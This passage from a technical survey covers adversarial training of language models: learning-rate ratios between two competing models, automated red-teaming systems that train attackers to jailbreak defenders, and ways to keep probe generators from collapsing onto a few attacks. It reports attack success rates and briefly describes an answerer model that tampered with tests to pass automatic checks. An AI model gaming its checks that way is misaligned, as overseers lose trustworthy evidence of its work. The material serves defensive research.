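Most of the convergence theorems assume a fixed zero-sum game, so they don't apply to AdvGame, R-Zero or, strictly speaking, Self-RedTeam. In prover-verifier training, the verifier also changes, which alters both provers' payoffs.

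Reinforcement learning also changes the gradients. GRPO subtracts the mean from each group's rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a probe that the answerer gets right half the time and 0.3 for one that it gets right a tenth of the time. This multiplies the differences from the mean by 2 for the first probe and 3.3 for the second. The generator's rewards have their own groups and standard deviations, so the two models no longer follow opposite gradients of the same payoff. The cross terms in the two-topic game cancelled only because the models did follow such gradients. Clipping and adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the updates further.

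The benefit of a KL penalty should carry over better than the exact convergence rates. Near the reference model, the penalty rises in every direction of weight space that changes the model's outputs, so it damps circling much as the quadratic penalty does. But this holds only locally, and a penalty that is weak relative to the step size may not prevent circling.

In the two-topic game, one circle takes about 630 steps at $\eta=0.01$, so a run of a few hundred steps could look smooth only because it ended before the models returned to an earlier strategy.

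## Setting the relative speed of the two models

If the probe generator learns much faster than the answerer, it can adapt almost fully to each version of the answerer before the next update. It then stays near its best response, the strategy that scores highest against the current answerer, so the answerer trains against something close to its worst case, as in the minimax objective. An answerer that improves on dates by neglecting job titles gains little, because the generator switches to job titles before the answerer's next step.

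Relative speed also determines which model leads in the Stackelberg sense. The slower model leads, because the faster one responds to each of its moves before it makes another. In red-teaming, the answerer should be the slower model. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to commit first, so it should be slower. Prover-estimator debate requires the prover to lead, so the prover would have to learn more slowly than the estimator.

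The timescale ratio, written $\tau$, is the generator's learning speed divided by the answerer's. Equal speeds mean $\tau=1$.

### A game in which equal speeds fail

Suppose each model has one parameter, and the objective is

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac14y^2,$$

which the answerer minimises over $x$ and the generator maximises over $y$. Apart from a change of sign, this is half of a four-parameter example by Fiez and Ratliff. For a fixed $x$, the slope in the $y$ direction is $x-\tfrac12y$, so the generator's best response is $y=2x$. Substituting it gives

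$$f(x,2x)=-\tfrac12x^2+2x^2-x^2=\tfrac12x^2.$$

An answerer that always faces the best response therefore does best at $x=0$, and training ought to end at $x=y=0$.

This point isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the generator stayed at $y=0$, the answerer's loss would be $-\tfrac12x^2$, so the answerer could lower its loss by moving away from zero in either direction. Staying at zero is best for the answerer only because the generator responds when it moves, so the generator has to respond quickly enough to keep it there.

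With very small steps, gradient descent-ascent follows the equations

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\tau\left(x-\tfrac12y\right),\qquad\text{with matrix}\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\ \tau&-\tau/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-variable linear system returns to zero exactly when its matrix has a positive determinant and a negative trace. The determinant of $M$ is $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}+\tau=\tfrac{\tau}{2}$, which is always positive. The trace is $1-\tfrac{\tau}{2}$, where the $1$ comes from the answerer's tendency to move away from zero and the $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}$ comes from the generator's tendency to settle at its best response. The trace is negative only if $\tau>2$, which means the generator must learn more than twice as fast as the answerer.

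With simultaneous steps and an answerer step size of $\eta=0.1$, the distance from zero grows roughly 14-fold in 100 steps if the two models train at equal speeds. At $\tau=4$, it shrinks to about 2% of its starting value. Training diverges again above $\tau\approx44$, because the generator's steps are so large that they overshoot the best response by more than they correct.

Reversing the sign of $f$ gives a more worrying case. The objective becomes $\tfrac12x^2-xy+\tfrac14y^2$, and by the same calculation zero is stable only if $\tau<2$. But when $x=0$, the generator's payoff is $\tfrac14y^2$, which is lowest at $y=0$. Training at equal speeds therefore settles on the generator's worst possible attack. The run would appear to have converged and the answerer would appear safe, although any other attack would do better.

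### Strict local minmax points

Nobody can compare an answerer's weights with every other possible setting, so a usable definition of the right solution has to be local. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a local minmax point by two conditions. No small change to the generator improves the generator's objective, and no small change to the answerer improves the answerer's objective once the generator has made a small change in response. The generator's change may be much larger than the answerer's, as long as it shrinks to zero when the answerer's does.

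When $f$ has second derivatives, there is a stricter version that is easier to check. Write $f_{xx}$, $f_{xy}$ and $f_{yy}$ for the matrices of second derivatives. A strict local minmax point is one where both gradients are zero and

$$f_{yy}\prec0,\qquad f_{xx}-f_{xy}\,f_{yy}^{-1}\,f_{yx}\succ0.$$

The first condition (all eigenvalues negative) means that the generator is at a local maximum of its payoff, and the second (all eigenvalues positive) means that the answerer is at a local minimum after allowing for the generator's replies. In the first example above, the second expression is $-1-(1)(-2)(1)=1$, the curvature of $\tfrac12x^2$. The point fails the corresponding test for a strict local Nash equilibrium, which requires $f_{xx}$ alone to be positive, because $f_{xx}=-1$.

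The best solution overall may not be a local solution. Jin and colleagues give the example $f(x,y)=0.2\,xy-\cos y$. The answerer's best choice is $x=0$, where the generator has two equally good attacks, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. But while the generator stays near $\pi$, the answerer can lower its loss by making $x$ negative. The attack at $-\pi$ would then score higher, but gradient steps can't take the generator there because its payoff dips in between. Making the generator faster doesn't help, because speed keeps it near the best of the nearby strategies, and it may miss a better attack of a quite different kind.

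### What the theorems guarantee

Researchers first used the idea widely in GANs. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives the discriminator and the image generator separate learning rates and proves that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the discriminator would converge if the image generator were held fixed, and that the image generator would then converge too. These are strong assumptions, but unlike most later results, this one doesn't require the two models' losses to be exact opposites.

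Jin and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ tends to infinity, the points where training can stably settle become the strict local minmax points, except possibly where $f_{yy}$ is singular (has a zero eigenvalue). They assume a twice-differentiable zero-sum objective and infinitely small steps. They also prove that no fixed $\tau$ works for every game, because for any $\tau$ there is one game in which a strict local minmax point is unstable and another in which training can settle at a point that solves neither model's problem.

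In practice, the ratio must be finite. Fiez and Ratliff proved that each strict local minmax point has a finite threshold $\tau^*$ and is stable for every larger ratio. They assume that neither of the two matrices in the strict conditions is singular. Any point that is stable at equal speeds but is not a strict local minmax point becomes unstable once the ratio is large enough. If the ratio is above $\tau^*$ and the learning rate is small enough, ordinary training steps that start near a strict local minmax point converge to it. The convergence results extend to noisy gradients.

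The formula for $\tau^*$ gives exactly 2 in the example, but it is infeasible to compute for a language model because it requires the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two models' parameter counts. For two models with eight billion parameters each, that is about $6\times10^{19}$ rows. The theorem also excludes the two-topic game, where $f_{yy}=0$ and no ratio makes both models settle. A KL penalty on the generator adds the missing curvature, so the penalty and the ratio work best together.

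Fiez and Ratliff found a similar interaction when they trained GANs on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). Tuning the ratio together with weight averaging and a penalty on the discriminator's slope substantially improved a standard measure of image quality. They found a trade-off between the ratio and the penalty. Their theory suggests why, since training with a penalised discriminator converges locally at every positive ratio under common assumptions about GANs.

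The required ratio of the generator's step size to the answerer's depends on how quickly the generator can follow the answerer's changes. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, give a ratio for the case where the generator's problem is easy. The answerer's objective can have any smooth shape, but the generator's must be strongly concave, which means it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere by at least $\mu$. Let $\ell$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of $f$ can change, and let $\kappa=\ell/\mu$. Their theorem uses a step size of about $1/\ell$ for the generator and about $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$ for the answerer, so the ratio is of order $\kappa^2$.

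The factor $\kappa$ is squared because two effects multiply. When the answerer moves, the generator's best response can move up to $\kappa$ times as far, and each generator step closes only about $1/\kappa$ of the remaining gap. The generator therefore trails its best response by up to about $\kappa^2$ times the length of an answerer step. The answerer has to take steps smaller by that factor, or it will follow the gradient for an out-of-date generator.

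Let $\Phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$ be the answerer's worst-case loss. With these step sizes, training reaches a point where the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $\epsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$. If the generator's objective is concave but can be flat, the step-size ratio grows to order $1/\epsilon^4$ and the number of steps to order $1/\epsilon^6$. Halving the permitted slope then multiplies the ratio by 16.

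Lin and colleagues state that the last version of the answerer may not be a good one. Their theorem guarantees that training passes through a good version at some point, and their algorithm returns a version chosen at random from the run. The generator may also keep changing after the answerer has stopped improving. In the two-topic game, a generator that always plays its best response switches between attacking only dates and attacking only job titles, while the answerer stays within a step of the right balance. This switching is acceptable if developers intend to discard the generator.

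*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives the result closest to reinforcement learning. It covers zero-sum games with several rounds, a finite number of situations and actions, and some chance of ending after every round. Each player sees the current situation, its own actions and its rewards, but not its opponent's actions. Both follow the policy gradient and sometimes act at random to keep exploring. If the slow player's learning rate is of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's of order $\epsilon^6$, the slow player's strategies come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible worst case, on average over the run. The number of games this takes grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the problem.

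The ratio here is $\epsilon^{-4.5}$, or about 32,000 for $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to make it small and expect that others can improve it. They also cite a 1990 finding by Anne Condon that supports the general idea. In a simple class of such games, two players who both switch to their best responses after every game can cycle forever, but the process converges if one player improves its policy gradually while the other plays its best response.

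Later work on the rule includes *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024), which cites TiAda, an algorithm that adapts the timescales during training.

None of these theorems gives a value of $\tau$ for two language models. Lin and colleagues assume that the generator's objective has no local maxima below the global one, and Daskalakis and colleagues assume that each player adjusts a separate probability for every action in every situation. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. The results of Jin and colleagues and of Fiez and Ratliff allow for neural networks, but only near a solution that training has already found.

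### Changing the speed in practice

The most direct way to speed up the generator is to give it a higher learning rate. Another way is to take several generator steps for each answerer step. Jin and colleagues note that with small steps, taking $\tau$ generator steps per answerer step has essentially the same effect as a learning rate $\tau$ times as high. In reinforcement learning, however, every extra step needs its own batch of sampled and graded text, while a higher learning rate needs no extra batches.

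Lin and colleagues compared the two methods by training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the images. One version took 20 steps to find harmful changes for each classifier step, with both learning rates set to 0.001. The other alternated single steps but reduced the classifier's learning rate to 0.00005, which gives the same ratio of 20. The second version, in which the classifier took frequent small steps instead of occasional large ones, consistently reached higher accuracy for the same training time on three datasets.

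Training in longer phases moves in the opposite direction, because one model takes many steps while the other stands still. The game from the start of this section shows the danger. Suppose the generator reaches its best response, $y=2x$, and the answerer then takes $k$ steps against it. Each step multiplies $x-y$ by $1+\eta$, so by the end of the phase $x$ has become

$$2x-(1+\eta)^k x=\big(2-(1+\eta)^k\big)\,x.$$

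At $\eta=0.1$, one step leaves the answerer at $0.9x$, and seven steps take it almost to zero. Twelve steps take it to about $-1.14x$, farther from zero than it started. If every phase is that long, training diverges even though the generator's response is optimal each time. The number 12 is specific to this game and step size, but any answerer that trains for too long against a frozen generator can overshoot.

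Language-model systems usually have short phases and equal or nearly equal learning rates, as MAGIC does. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, which uses separate adapters, the attacker's learning rate is a third of the defender's. Measured by learning rates, $\tau$ is therefore ⅓, which is lower than the theorems recommend.

Learning rates are only a rough guide to speed. Under GRPO, a generator that nearly always fails barely improves, whatever its learning rate. If it starts training too weak to find any faults, it may never catch up with the answerer.

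### A head start for the attacker

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a red-teaming system called AdvGRPO. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. Nearly all attacks failed, so the reward for resisting them varied little.

The attacker therefore trains first, spending 200 steps learning to write single-message attacks against GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the eventual defender. Joint training then starts with this attacker and an untrained Qwen2.5-7B defender. The two models alternate every ten steps, for up to 500 steps. They have the same learning rate, but the attacker's KL penalty is twice as strong as the defender's. Half of the requests the defender receives are benign.

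The attacker succeeded often at first, and its reward fell as the defender improved. Both rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. To find out which parts of the schedule mattered, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times for 300 steps. These are the averages in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

| | Full schedule | Turns of one step | No head start |
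|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
| Compliance, harmless XSTest prompts | 95.6 ± 1.8 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

The head start appears to help. Without it, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose by ten percentage points and the spread between runs tripled, so its main benefit may be to prevent an occasional bad run. Turn length made much less difference. Most of the gaps between ten-step and one-step turns are smaller than the variation between runs, and three runs are too few to say more. (The paper labels the one-step version "without alternating", but the models still take turns.) All versions remained helpful on benign requests. The experiment did not test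 the ratio itself, because the learning rates were equal in every version.

Using a larger attacker is another way to bring the generator closer to its best response. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one cut the success rate of attacks on the finished defender from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, which suggests that the extra pressure can make a defender too cautious. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern fits the theory, in which a stronger generator gives the answerer a harder worst case.

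### When the second model is too fast

A fast generator is an advantage in the convergence theorems because they assume that the answerer can always measure which direction is better, however badly it is doing. An answerer that learns from a few sampled attempts often can't. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a probe, each with the same chance of passing. The group contributes to the answerer's reward gradient only if it contains both passes and failures. This happens in more than 99% of groups when the chance of passing is 50%, in about 57% when it is 10%, and in only 15% when it is 2%. A generator at its exact best response could therefore leave the answerer with almost nothing to learn from.

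A similar effect appears in simulated robot control. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker against an adversary that disturbs its movements. An unrestricted adversary kept the walker collapsed or close to falling, where it learned little about walking. Wu and colleagues then penalised the adversary for disturbing a walker that was already unsteady. Across five runs, this raised the walker's returns and reduced the variation between runs. Strengthening the attacks at those moments instead badly destabilised training. The comparison with language models is loose, because a fallen walker stays down for many steps, whereas most probes end after one exchange. It is closer for attacks that continue over several messages, where one early mistake can spoil the rest of the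 conversation.

One remedy is to update the faster model only when it falls behind. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to train an answerer against a discriminator, as in a GAN, instead of a probe generator. Its job is similar, since it looks for signs that a text came from the answerer and not from a person. The answerer's reward is zero if its output fails an automatic check, such as a program's tests. Otherwise, the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output.

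The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, so that its judgements are informative when the answerer starts to learn. After that, the two models have equal learning rates, but the discriminator updates only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. In effect, $\tau$ drops to zero when the discriminator's accuracy reaches 80% and returns to its normal value when the accuracy falls below that threshold.

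The limit exists because Damani and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If the discriminator gives a group of correct answers probabilities between 0.2 and 0.6, some answers earn clearly more than others. If it rates them all as almost certainly written by a model, with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.03, the differences in reward and the update are both about 20 times smaller.

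The discriminator could still adapt when necessary. In an arithmetic task, the answerer could pass the automatic check by tampering with the tests. Tampering became more common around step 30, then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering was common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of model output. After training, the answerer tampered about 1% of the time, whereas every version trained on the test results without a discriminator did so more than 96% of the time. So the second model doesn't have to stay at its best response throughout training if it can catch up before the answerer settles into bad behaviour.

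Damani and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the discriminator's input and the reward formula, but not the warm-up or the 80% threshold, so their analysis doesn't show how much those two contributed. The schedule was not enough when the discriminator read whole stories instead of summaries. The discriminator then relied heavily on story length, and the length of the answerer's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

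A fast generator can also overfit to the current version of the answerer. A best response tends to concentrate on whichever weakness currently gives the most reward, so the answerer gets little training against other attacks. The answerer can then overfit to the generator, as MAGIC's defender did to its attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues try to limit this by stopping early. They use the version of the defender from when the attack reward first levels off, because further training adds little and risks fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. "Do Anything Now" prompts, which differ from anything their attacker wrote, still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

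## Keeping the generator from repeating a few kinds of probe

An answerer that trains on a wide range of probes has fewer unfamiliar ones left to fail on. But reinforcement learning pushes the generator toward repeating itself, because once it has found a probe that earns reward, reusing that probe is safer than looking for another. The answerer then becomes well prepared for only a few kinds of probe.

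### Why reward narrows the generator

Suppose a generator picks probe $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives reward $r_i$ for it. Its expected reward is $\sum_i p_i r_i$. If two probes tie for the highest reward, the expected reward is the same whether the generator splits evenly between them or always uses one, so the objective does not reward variety.

Training then tends to favour whichever of the two is already more common. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each probe, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives

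$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of probe $i$, its reward minus the current average. Suppose two probes always expose a fault, a third never does, and their probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both successful probes have an advantage of 0.4. But the first has an update signal of 0.16 and the second only 0.08, because the generator samples the first twice as often. The first therefore pulls further ahead although it is no better.

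The paper's conclusion that the ratio between the two grows exponentially is too strong for this example. The advantage of the successful probes here equals the share of failing ones, so the drift slows as failures become rare. But it never reverses, and nothing in the objective restores the balance.

A KL penalty changes the optimum to the tilted reference policy, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Take three kinds of probe. Kind A exposes a fault 80% of the time, and kinds B and C do so 75% of the time. The reference model writes them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The optimal generator then uses them in these proportions:

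| Penalty strength $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 59.4% | 19.8% |
| 0.1 | 29.2% | 53.1% | 17.7% |
| 0.01 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lead of five percentage points hardly matters at $\beta=1$ but is almost decisive at $\beta=0.01$. B stays three times as common as C in every row because the two earn equal rewards, which leaves the reference model's odds between them unchanged. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) identifies both effects and concludes that a generator with a weak penalty collapses because it is optimising its objective correctly.

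GRPO can amplify small reward gaps because it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one A, three Bs and one C, that standard deviation is 0.02, so a gap of 0.05 becomes 2.5.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a generator with a KL penalty gives every possible output a probability above zero, and infers that the generator cannot collapse. This is true only if collapse means that an output's probability reaches exactly zero. In the last row of the table, B has a probability of about $6\times10^{-22}$, which is too small for any training run to sample it.

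Rewarding every successful probe equally removes the gap between A and B, but a neural network can still collapse onto a few kinds of probe. As the penalty weakens, the ideal generator produces successful probes in the same proportions as the reference model and drops those that fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, a weak penalty favours the one with the highest success rate, however narrow. Suppose a varied generator succeeds 95% of the time at a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, and a narrow one succeeds 99% of the time at a divergence of 5. The narrow one scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below 0.01.

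A stronger penalty preserves more variety, but according to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), it also lowers accuracy on the training task and can hold back a model that starts out weak.

Researchers first described mode collapse in GANs, where the image generator often produced only a few kinds of image. A GAN's discriminator can learn to recognise an image that the generator overuses. A frozen defender can't adapt to repeated attacks, which may be why Liu and colleagues' attacker varied its tactics much less against one than against a defender that was also learning. Training against several defenders also adds variety. But as the challenger-solver experiments below show, a learning opponent doesn't always prevent collapse.

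### Paying for novelty

The problem appeared in early experiments on automated red-teaming. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions that might provoke offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Before training, 3.7% of the questions succeeded. After reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty they tried, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human testers.

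Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a direct reward for novelty. Leaving out the KL penalty, their generator's reward for a probe $x$ is

$$R(x)+\lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)-\lambda_E\log\pi(x).$$

Here $R$ measures how toxic the target's reply is. The two $B$ terms compare the probe with all the probes the generator has written so far in training. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls as the probe shares more short word sequences with those earlier probes, an overlap measured by Self-BLEU. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as the probe's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, gets closer to theirs. The last term is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general.

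The full reward produced more varied probes than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three main target models, with a similar or higher success rate. The entropy bonus alone contributed little. Raising the KL weight increased variety but lowered the success rate too much. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, still gave much less variety than the novelty rewards.

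The method also found 196 prompts that led Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with extensive safety training, to give replies that the classifier rated as toxic. That number may be inflated, because the four examples that Hong and colleagues print are harmless questions with odd but polite replies. This suggests that the classifier made mistakes and the generator learned to find them.

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this method on the same model with a different classifier. None of the probes worked, although they were varied, with an average cosine distance of 0.85 between embeddings (0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated).

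Adding novelty to the reward makes this outcome possible. Suppose a successful probe earns 1, and novelty on a scale from 0 to 1 earns up to $w$ more. A familiar probe that works, with novelty 0.1, earns $1+0.1w$. A new one that fails, with novelty 0.9, earns $0.9w$. If $w$ is above 1.25, the generator earns more from the new probe that fails. Even a smaller weight can have this effect when successes are so rare that the generator is rewarded only for novelty. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning and that the right values may depend on the model and task.

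### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another remedy changes what the generator is aiming for. If it used each kind of probe in proportion to its reward, A, B and C in the earlier example would get 34.8%, 32.6% and 32.6%. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model towards this kind of target. The version that Lee and colleagues use for red-teaming aims for

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;S(x)^{a}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{b},$$

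where $S(x)$ is the classifier's score for how harmful the reply is, and the reference model's probability keeps the probes readable.

With $b=1$, this is the distribution that a KL penalty of strength $1/a$ would produce if the reward were $\log S$, so the method has the same sensitivity as before. The difference in scores multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.07 when $a=1$ and by about 635 when $a=100$, the largest value that Lee and colleagues tried. They had trouble finding a setting that gave both variety and success, so they added a second stage, which trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the successful, readable probes from the first stage, with equal weight on each.

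Against Gemma-2b-it, the first stage alone succeeded 11.6% of the time, and the two stages together succeeded 85.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5% by producing almost the same prompt every time. When the team tried the probes on ten other models, the repeated prompt failed completely on nine of them, while the two-stage generator's probes succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on each.

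Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trace the remaining collapse partly to one number in the GFlowNet loss. To make probabilities proportional to rewards, the model has to estimate the total reward over all possible texts, and a bad estimate can drive it towards a few high-scoring probes. Their loss compares two probes at a time, so the total cancels:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

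They also skip pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise in the grader.

Nonsense text is a harder problem. The classifier often gives it a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there are far more meaningless strings than meaningful ones. If 1,000 meaningless strings each score 0.2, a generator that samples in proportion to reward will write A, B or C only about 1% of the time. Without a safeguard, training with either the old loss or the new one produced no successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero if a probe's least likely words are too improbable under the reference model. This raised the number of distinct attacks to 108, and skipping the noisy pairs raised it to 121.

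In the main comparison, each method wrote 1,024 probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last column groups the successful ones by similarity and counts the groups, averaged over three trials:

| Generator's training | Probes that succeed | Distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO and Stable-GFlowNet look equally good by success rate, which doesn't measure the variety of their attacks. Stable-GFlowNet's more varied attacks were also better training data than the earlier GFlowNet's. The target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks after fine-tuning on the earlier GFlowNet's, but it failed on only 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's attacks after fine-tuning on Stable-GFlowNet's. However, all these generators trained against a frozen target, so the results don't show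 how well the methods would work if the rewards kept changing.

Two other methods keep ordinary reinforcement learning and adjust the rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the fraction of the group with that outcome. If six of eight successful probes are of one kind and two are of another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the common kind and 4 for the rarer kind. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the adjusted version covered all four. Applying this to free text requires a way to sort probes into kinds. Otherwise all eight texts count as different, the method divides every reward by ⅛, and the correction has no effect.

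GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. At the optimum, two outputs are equally likely when their difference in reward offsets their difference in $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a bonus of 0.11 for C and 0.06 for A would give all three kinds of probe the same probability. The method increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in models that design molecules, but the experiments did not involve a probe generator.

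### Varied wording and varied skills

Two probes can have almost no words in common and still test the same thing. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is solved the same way as one about vehicles and their wheels, so an answerer that can solve one learns little from the other.

R-Zero, the challenger-solver system described earlier, penalises problems that share word sequences with others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell during training while the problems became more repetitive. They had GPT-4o judge whether each new problem was equivalent to any of the three closest problems from earlier iterations. The share judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

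The challenger was exploiting two gaps in the penalty. It could reuse problems from earlier batches, and it could change a problem's story without changing its mathematics. R-Diverse addresses the first with a memory of past problems and the second by comparing solution procedures. A coding model turns each problem $q$ into a short program with generic variable names, and a second model converts the program into an embedding $\phi(q)$. The challenger then pays a penalty of

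$$\tfrac12\Big[\max_{e\in M}\cos(\phi(q),e)-0.5\Big]_+ +\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in M}\cos(\phi(q),e)-0.25\Big]_+,$$

where $M$ is the memory and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term discourages copying any one past problem, and the second discourages staying in a region that the challenger has already covered. The within-batch penalty also uses the new embeddings, and the solver retrains on some of the stored problems.

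The effect over five iterations was large for the smaller model. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| | Before training | After 3 iterations | After 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With the 4B model, R-Zero lost nearly all of its gains. R-Diverse's final score fell from 52.6 to 49.6 without its memory component, and to 50.5 when it went back to comparing wording, so each part helped. The share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, so more than half of the new problems still repeated old ones. Li and colleagues note that their way of comparing problems may not suit tasks that are hard to express as a program, and most red-teaming would fall into that category.

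Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divides the subject matter in advance. His system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 clusters by their embeddings and keeps a running count $n_c$ of how many new problems land in each cluster $c$. The reward for a problem with solve rate $p$ is

$$g(p)\left(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right),$$

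where $\bar n$ is the average count and $g$ depends on difficulty. It peaks at a solve rate of 75% and is zero below 50% or above 90%. Because the novelty bonus multiplies this term, a problem of unsuitable difficulty earns nothing, however unusual it is.

The untrained model's problems covered 89 of the 128 clusters. R-Zero reduced this to 65, and more than a third of its problems fell into one cluster, which consisted almost entirely of near-identical questions about dividing polynomials. Prism's problems covered 107 clusters.

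The effect on the solver is less certain. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 79.6% with R-Zero to 81.0% with Prism, a difference of seven problems. Lowering the bonus weight from 5 to 1 gave 78.3%, which is worse than having no bonus. Mishra attributes this to the small bonus being too weak to help, but that would not explain a fall below the baseline, so variation between runs may be as large as the effect. He also reports rerunning R-Zero for the comparison, yet five of its seven scores match Li and colleagues' results to two decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence.

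*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the challenger can write and leaves the reward unchanged. For each batch, the method blocks a random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary, except the tokens it needs for formatting. If the challenger has settled on a template, some of the template's words will often be unavailable, and because the blocked words change with each batch, the challenger cannot settle on fixed substitutes either.

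In their measurements of ordinary R-Zero training, nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second iterations. The solver was learning too, but that didn't prevent the collapse, apparently because nothing outside the two models checks that a problem is hard for a good reason. The challenger can keep using any template that reliably makes the solver's answers disagree.

With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, the 8B solver's average score after five iterations was 43.8%, compared with 39.4% without blocking. Most of the gain came from small contest sets where scores varied a lot between runs, and the MATH-500 score fell slightly, from 69.9% to 68.1%. For the 4B solver, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3% to 39.3%, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5%. Blocking also hurt performance when an 8B challenger wrote problems for a 4B solver.

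A separate experiment gives better evidence that the problems themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final problems from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers a stronger model confirmed, and used them to train a new 4B solver. The solver averaged 41.3% when trained on problems from the restricted challenger and 38.2% when trained on problems from the ordinary one.

### Measuring variety

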